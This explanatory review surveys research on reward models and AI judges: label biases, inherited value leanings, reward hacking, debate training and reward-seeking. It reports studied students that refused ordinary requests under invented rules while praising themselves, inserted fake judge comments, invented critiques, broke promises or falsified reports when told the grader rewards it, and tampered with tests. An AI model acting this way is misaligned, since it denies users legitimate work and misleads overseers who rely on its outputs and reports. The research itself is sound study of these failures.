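Long answers often contain more information than short ones, so a reward model may score them higher for the information rather than the length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) edited answers to separate such effects. They studied five features common in language models' writing: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, then rewrote each answer to add the feature without changing anything else. In one jargon version,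 "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting also causes accidental changes, so GPT-4o rewrote the result to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites.

Four reward models scored each pair, and three people judged it. The reward models were built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset.

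The reward models' strongest preference among the five features was for structure. They chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They differed from people on other features, choosing the padded answer 60.1% of the time, against 33.7% for people, and the answer full of jargon 47.5% of the time, against 20.9%. They had no real preference about jargon, while people disliked it. Across all five features, the reward models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

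Some of that conflict comes from disagreement among the human judges. The paper scores a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three judges flipping coins would average 75% agreement, or slightly less if some votes are ties. Agreement was 71.9% on the length pairs and 74.1% on the flattery pairs. The majority verdict on any one of these pairs therefore means little, and even a faultless reward model would often conflict with it. The overall rates are more trustworthy because noise in single verdicts tends to average out over about a hundred pairs. Agreement was highest on vagueness (85.7%), but the three judges there were the paper's own authors, since the questions required knowledge of the field.

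Bharadwaj and colleagues also gave the pairs to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the kind of model that writes AI labels. These models chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time and the reward models' rate was close to the human one. A developer who replaced human labels with labels from one of these models could introduce a bias toward flattery that the study's reward models don't have, at least with a prompt like the study's, which only asked which response was better.

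### Who labeled the audited data

To find the source of the reward models' preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one answer was structured, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. People made few of these choices, although the paper describes them as human. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the origins of the 81,973 pairs in the first version of the dataset.

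| Source of the pairs | Number | Share | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | Scores from ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule applied to GPT-4's judgments |

Liu and colleagues list the WildGuardMix labels as human too. For these pairs, they ranked a refusal above a compliant answer if the prompt was harmful and below it if the prompt was harmless. This required judging whether the prompt was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 made these judgments when they filtered the training data, and that people who checked a sample of 500 agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the prompts and 95% of the refusals. The audited reward models were trained on a later version of Skywork with about 5,000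 fewer Magpie pairs, which leaves the human share at around 9%.

The 65.5% therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's preferences. ArmoRM also influenced which pairs entered the dataset, because Liu and colleagues kept the Magpie pairs with the highest average ArmoRM scores, the top 30% in math and in coding and the top 10% elsewhere. They had noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers by an 8B Llama model above those by 70B versions, and suspected a bias. To correct for it, they subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores before selecting pairs, but they left ArmoRM's labels unchanged.

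The audit is more relevant to AI feedback than its description suggests, because a reward model labeled most of the data. Four newer reward models trained on that data ended up with preferences that only partly match people's. The features correlated with the newer models' choices at +0.36 on average and with people's choices at −0.12.

To repair a reward model, Bharadwaj and colleagues take training pairs in which neither answer has the unwanted feature, have GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and train the model further on 500 to 1,000 of these new labelled pairs. The average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' rates and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

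Jargon and vagueness account for most of the improvement. For structure and flattery, the conflict rose by about four points, which is within the margin of error. The reward models hadn't scored these features too highly to begin with, and every added pair trains them to penalize the feature whether or not people dislike it. GPT-4o produced both the training and test answers with the same rewriting instructions, so the repair may work less well on unedited text.

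### Tastes that people share

Training on human labels can also make a model wordy. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) analyzed MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 human annotators. The annotators preferred an answer at least 1.5 times as long as the alternative about 73% of the time, and they preferred an answer with Markdown formatting over one without it at about the same rate.

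Training on these labels made answers longer but did not clearly make formatting more common. After DPO, the average answer grew from 289 tokens to 385 in a small Qwen model and from 310 to 378 in Llama 3.1 8B. The share of formatted answers, adjusted for length, rose from 58% to 62% in the Qwen model and from 56% to 57% in Llama, and both changes are within the variation between runs. The share had plenty of room to rise or fall. The strength of a preference in the labels is evidently a poor guide to how much the student's behavior will change, so an audit of the labels alone can't predict that change.

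Which human judgment an AI labeler should match is also debatable. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They then asked language models to write answers aimed at four levels of popularity. As the target rose, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. The paper uses "AI preference" to mean these changes, so it isn't a measure of training labels. Among the real answers, votes were associated more with emotional appeal and memorable phrasing, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning.

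In the paper's one test of judging, four language models ranked real answers to the same question. The average correlation between their rankings and the votes ranged from −0.127 for ChatGPT to 0.182 for Claude. A simple predictor that used scores for logic, emotion and expression reached 0.359.

Votes also depend on when an answer appeared and who saw it, so these low correlations don't show that the judges assess quality poorly. When people compared a model's answer side by side with a matched real one, they preferred the model's in 60.4% of 134 comparisons, even though they thought the real one looked more human 93.3% of the time. Preference labels come from this kind of comparison, so AI preferences and votes may differ partly because choosing the better of two answers is a different task from upvoting one while scrolling.

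### Freedom and love

Values are harder to measure than style, which is easy to vary in an answer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used questions with one-word answers, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as a reply, which gave a complete ranking without sampling any text. They then used a word list from psychology to find where two groups of words ranked: *agency* words, which concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and *communion* words, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship).

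They tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than models built on Google's Gemma did. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. On average, five of the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens were communion words and none were agency words. The Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. An earlier study had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

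The difference exists before any preference training. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already differ in this way in the probabilities they give these words, both as chat models and in their raw pretrained form. The researchers also used the identity behind DPO, by which the log ratio of two models' probabilities acts as a reward that would turn one into the other. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, they score the word by

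$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor keeps out words that neither model would use. On the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 chat model with a Llama 3 chat model.

In a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical data. With the Skywork pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed for about a third of the run and then persisted. The Gemma reward model's scores had risen for words like "choice", and the Llama model's for words like "families". A second dataset gave similar results, and closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even then, a gap remained between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Gemma or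 Llama.

Both reward models were trained on the same labels, so the remaining gap must come from the starting models. The labels did move the two closer together. ArmoRM was built on Llama 3 8B, so it may have passed on Llama's values through the Skywork labels. That would fit the Gemma reward model's move toward agency, but not the Llama reward model's move toward communion.

These results concern only single words, and the researchers did not train any student models with these reward models. A reward model's ranking of "Love" and "Freedom" may have little effect on a student's advice about changing jobs, because many other properties of the answer also affect its reward.

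### Where a model gets its opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the values expressed in full answers at many points during training. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 topics, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

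Training Llama 3 3B to imitate WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of its answers on immigration that were neutral by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training the same model to imitate Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the supportive share by 15 points and hardly changed the neutral share. The models picked up these leanings from the datasets, where 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive.

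The next stage was preference training on Anthropic's human-labeled dialogues or on UltraFeedback, whose labels rest on GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10, as *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) describes. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage changes values little or not at all, but their UltraFeedback results support this less clearly. Across three training algorithms and three topics (abortion, immigration and climate change), the neutral share fell in all nine cases, by 5 to 24 points. The largest change was a 27-point rise in support on climate change under SimPO, a relative of DPO. That is more than Alpaca changed the student's support on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues describe no run with shuffled labels, so the cause may be further training on UltraFeedback's text rather than GPT-4's choices.

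The researchers' explanation for the small effects is convincing, though. The two answers in an ordinary pair seldom take different sides, so choosing between them gives a labeler little opportunity to express an opinion. For the same reason, agreement with people is limited evidence about a labeler's values. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that a reward model trained only on its labels predicted human choices better than open-source baselines did, by more than six points on average, but few of those choices are likely to have depended on values.

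To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained one set of students to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 53 points when trained to prefer support. When trained to prefer opposition, the student moved only part of the way toward that stance, which it had rarely expressed after imitation. SimPO raised support by 15 points, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had almost no effect in either direction. Labels can therefore change a student's opinions if the paired answers take different positions and the algorithm allows a large enough change.

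Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, compared the effects of the starting model and the preference data. In their test, which comes from research on politeness, a model chooses one of eight phrases to say to someone whose cake deserves, for example, one star out of five. From many such choices, the researchers estimate how much weight the model gives to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They trained models in eight ways, combining two starting models (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), two datasets (UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogues) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). The starting model appeared to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm, and the largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training.

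This design probably understates the effect of the labels. In the PPO runs, the rewards came from ArmoRM regardless of which dataset the students used, so the dataset's own labels could affect those students only through an earlier stage, in which they imitated the winning answers.

Across these studies, ordinary preference labels usually had a smaller effect than either imitation or the starting model. Imitation mattered most for stated opinions, and the starting model mattered most for one-word values and politeness. No study varied all three, and each measured something different, so it is uncertain whether imitation or the starting model matters more overall.

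### Written principles and the labeler's own leanings

Developers usually tell an AI labeler what to look for, and those instructions might override its default preferences. Rewriting the principles seemed to make the models trained with Constitutional AI less preachy. Changing only the labeling prompt also improved the summaries in the trial by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, but the old and new prompts didn't express different values.

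Murthy and colleagues provide some evidence that a short instruction can change how a model weighs honesty against kindness. They told commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. The weight the models gave each value shifted in the expected direction, and by more than it did for people given the same goals. But these models were choosing what to say, and a model that speaks more bluntly when asked may not prefer the blunter answer when it compares two written by others.

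Instructions have done much less against biases that a judge may be unable to detect in itself. When researchers warned judges about self-preference or about leniency toward related models, the bias remained. A plausible reason is that a labeler can follow a principle about something visible in the text, such as a lecture or a compliment, but can't correct for a familiarity it can't identify. If so, written principles should work fairly well against flattery and preachiness and poorly against a preference for text like the labeler's own. The labeler's own preferences would also still determine the label when both answers satisfy the principle equally well.

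### When a taste looks like quality

An association between labels and a reward model's choices doesn't show which step of the pipeline caused it. The Skywork reward models' tolerance of jargon might come from ArmoRM's labels, from the use of ArmoRM's scores to select pairs, or from the Gemma and Llama models they were trained from. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not run their edited pairs through those starting models, and the results on agency and communion show that a starting model's leanings can persist through training on this same dataset.

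A second limit would remain even if the auditor knew every step. Ferrara and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry formula with a bias $\theta_k$ for each labeler $k$:

$$P_k(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r_1 + \theta_k\delta_1 - r_2 - \theta_k\delta_2\big)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the true rewards, and $\delta$ is 1 for an answer with a certain feature, such as bullet points, and 0 otherwise. Adding the same amount to the true reward of every bulleted answer and subtracting it from every labeler's bias leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So no number of labels can show whether bullet points make answers better or all the labelers merely like them.

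The labels can be used to see how the labelers' biases differ from one another if the labelers judged enough of the same pairs. MultiPref has 227 annotators to compare. A dataset labeled by one language model allows no such comparison, and adding a second model would expose only the biases on which the two differ. Ferrara and colleagues therefore let the developer choose whether to keep a feature as common as it was in the starting model's answers or set another rate. When set to keep the starting model's rate, their method removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added on MultiPref.

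## Long training runs against an AI judge

In the direct scoring that Lee, Phatale and colleagues tried, an AI judge scores the student's answers during training. Such a judge can make far more mistakes than a fixed preference dataset contains, because the student keeps writing new answers. When the judge overrates an answer, training also makes similar answers more likely, which gives the judge more of them to overrate.

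Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a trick that the judge overrates, and that each training step raises the odds of the trick by 1%. The trick would appear in about 2% of answers after 300 steps, 51% after 700 and 95% after 1,000. Neither a short trial run nor a test of the judge on the student's early answers would give much warning, since hardly any of those answers contain the trick.

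### Scoring the same answers twice

In *reward hacking*, a student earns more reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of getting better at the task. The training score rises either way, so researchers need a second measurement to tell the difference. For mathematics, they can compare the student's answers with known solutions. For open-ended questions, they can have a stronger judge grade the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using a judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise faster than the stronger judge's, the student is probably exploiting the training judge, although the stronger judge can also be wrong.

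Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of stronger judges to compare a weak training judge with a strong one. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge, which decided which rubric items an answer satisfied, was GPT-4o mini in some runs and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in others. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of newly credited rubric items that all three panel judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected.

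| Training judge | New credit rejected, medical | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise under GPT-4o mini could happen without any hacking. Once a student model stops making real progress, it deserves little new credit, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the credit it gets. The HealthBench results are harder to explain this way. The medical student model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked on that benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

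Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted material that was merely on the right topic. The students therefore seem to have exploited a general leniency more than any preference specific to GPT-4o mini.

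A stronger judge can't compensate for what the rubric leaves out. Even when the training judge was strong, models that graded by the rubric rated the trained student above its starting version, while models that graded without the rubric rated it below. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that writes out its reasoning is harder for students to exploit. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first, most of them after learning to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The researchers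 then used the judges' scores as the reward to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps. They had gpt-oss-120b grade these students on 1,000 new prompts.

Most students trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned close to the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

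The 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. The scores that gpt-oss-120b gave the models trained with these judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly. The table compares several judges. An agreement score of 100 means perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Did the two scores diverge? |
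|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning not copied from gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Yes |
| 8B, very short copied reasoning | 79.9 | Yes |
| 4B, long copied reasoning | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, long copied reasoning | 89.3 | No |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b didn't predict how training against it would go. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed most often, yet its students' scores diverged, while those of the less accurate 4B reasoning judge's students did not. In the earlier trials against human labels, labeler agreement was also a poor guide to how the finished student turned out.

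The high scores also came from hacking. A Llama student trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and add a passage praising its own refusal. For example, it refused to write an essay about the habits of successful people, and gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal a 9. The student used this strategy in all 100 answers the researchers inspected. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the strategy didn't stop it from working.

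The two scores had stayed close because both judges made the same mistake. Liu and colleagues found that copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was essential to this result. The smaller judges probably copied its blind spots too, which would explain the finding. The leakage score can miss a shared bias in the same way. The smallest judges, with 1.7 billion parameters, provide better evidence that reasoning itself helps. With those judges the scores did diverge, but the models trained with the reasoning judge reached a higher peak and declined less.

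The trick also worked on a public benchmark. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compared the Llama student's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The student scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored only 39.1%, but a Llama student trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers reached 86.2%, against 86.8% for o3. That student inserted extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so these results don't show how well the tricks would work on another company's judge. The students built on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower on the benchmark.

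The student had learned to exploit the fact that the judge could mistake claims inside an answer for facts about the task. It would be odd to say the student absorbed the judge's taste, since nothing suggests that gpt-oss-120b would itself refuse to write an essay about good habits.

### Predicting which errors a student will find

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies hacking under controlled conditions by planting known biases in a judge and tracking when students begin to exploit them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) instead tries to predict which of a judge's existing errors a student will exploit first.

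Their student, Qwen2.5 1.5B, solved math problems, and a judge compared its answers with the correct ones. The researchers collected 14 patterns of worthless answers that such judges sometimes accept, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct. Before training, they measured the share $p$ of the student's answers that showed each pattern and the share $f$ of problems on which the judge wrongly accepted it. With $N$ answers per training step, the expected number of undeserved rewards is the pattern's *exposure*:

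$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

At 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded less than once per step on average. The student should therefore learn the first pattern sooner, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

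In the main experiment, students adopted at least one pattern in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, they adopted the pattern with the highest exposure first. The judge's error rate alone would have predicted the first pattern in six of these runs, and the pattern's frequency in the student's answers would have predicted it in only two. The time to adoption was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

The researchers had added the patterns to the student's fine-tuning data because the original model almost never produced them. They rotated the amounts across runs, so the same judge evaluated students that favored different patterns. Three runs without added patterns led to no hacking. In six more runs, they added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions, and exposure was correct in all six. In another four runs, a rule blocked one pattern.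 Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern the student adopted in three of those runs, and the judge's error rate did so in none.

A judge that is more accurate overall can still be easier to exploit. One judge was 97.9% accurate in ordinary tests and another was 93.3% accurate, but on hard problems student models exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone punctuation mark as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Ordinary tests contain few such answers, so they largely miss this weakness.

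All the hacking occurred on hard problems. Because GRPO rewards are relative, an accepted answer counts for more when the judge accepts few others to the same problem. In a group of eight, if the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, which are close to the acceptance rates early in training on the hard and easy problems, respectively. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore changes the student much more on a hard problem than on an easy one.

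The method can only predict patterns that someone has thought to test, and only the first one to take hold. In several runs, a pattern that fooled the judge more often later replaced the first. Lyu and colleagues also stopped training after 300 steps, whereas the Llama student's scores from gpt-oss-120b rose sharply only after 700 or more. Before training, the Llama student presumably almost never produced the full sequence of refusal, invented rule and self-praise, so an audit at that point would have given the trick an exposure near zero.

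### Debate as a remedy

Developers may come to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next, in which case the judge would often be weaker than its student. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider this a natural way for development to proceed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they reproduced it by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They kept the correct answers out of the judged training and used them only to measure progress.

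In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, the student also acted as a critic, reading the solution and writing a critique for the judge. The judge voted eight times. If it accepted the solution in six of the eight votes, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gained by exposing errors.

In the baseline, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. The student's accuracy peaked early, then fell while its reward rose. The student learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

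With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline reached 72.6% and a student trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without known answers a developer can't tell when to stop training.

The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the student would have taken longer to find the judge's errors even if debate itself had no effect. Slower training explains the delay more easily than the higher peak, but a baseline run at the same learning rate would have made the comparison stronger.

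The critic can also hack the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Even with a limit, the critic sometimes objected to harmless ambiguities in the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy.

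When the judge was shown two solutions and asked which was better, as in ordinary preference labeling, hacking developed faster than in the baseline. It is also unclear how well debate would work on questions of taste or value, where a critic can't point to a wrong final answer.

### Learning to please whoever grades

A model can learn to write what its AI judge scores highly in two ways. It may pick up specific habits that the judge rewarded, such as frequent use of lists, and keep them when the judge changes. Or it may learn to infer what its current judge rewards and produce that, in which case its habits would change with a new judge.

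The studies of style, values and hidden traits in the earlier sections are about absorbed habits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces the pattern from Hahm and colleagues' keyword experiment in a simple simulation of GRPO, where an unrewarded trait spread along with answer quality if at least one answer had it at the start. Lyu and colleagues also studied fixed habits, since their student either adopted a pattern or didn't. The Llama student's self-praise and the Gemini student's fake comments are more ambiguous. Both address a grader, but a student could repeat them out of habit without any idea who is reading. Neither experiment changed what the student believed about its grader, so neither can show whether the student was writing for the grader or repeating a habit.

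Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models are *reward-seeking*, meaning that their behavior depends on what they believe the grader rewards. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its own grader supposedly rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

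Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the trend was strong on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, the preference changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority.

The researchers then tested the model on a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, though it needed the tool to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

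| Version of o3 | Told the grader rewards finishing the task | Told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing. It became mostly honest when it read instead that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty thus depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would earn reward. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

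These findings come from a single training run, and the documents described an automated grader of code, which is quite different from an AI judge of open-ended answers. Fine-tuning on so many invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues tested several alternative explanations for the trend, including that later versions learned the documents' content better, and found that none was enough to explain it.

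*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, notes that reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A student can repeat one trick without considering its grader, or consider its grader and still give honest answers. The two may still be linked. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to tamper with the tests that graded it when the safety organization Redwood Research trained it on coding tasks. The average gap between this version's two copies on one style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a similar version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

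More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts this, presumably because a habit that earns reward in one setting may fail in another, while finding out what earns reward helps in all of them. Training with a different rubric for every prompt could have the same effect. But if the rubrics are good, a student that works out what the grader will check and one that works out what the user needs will give the same answers, so the reward won't favor either.
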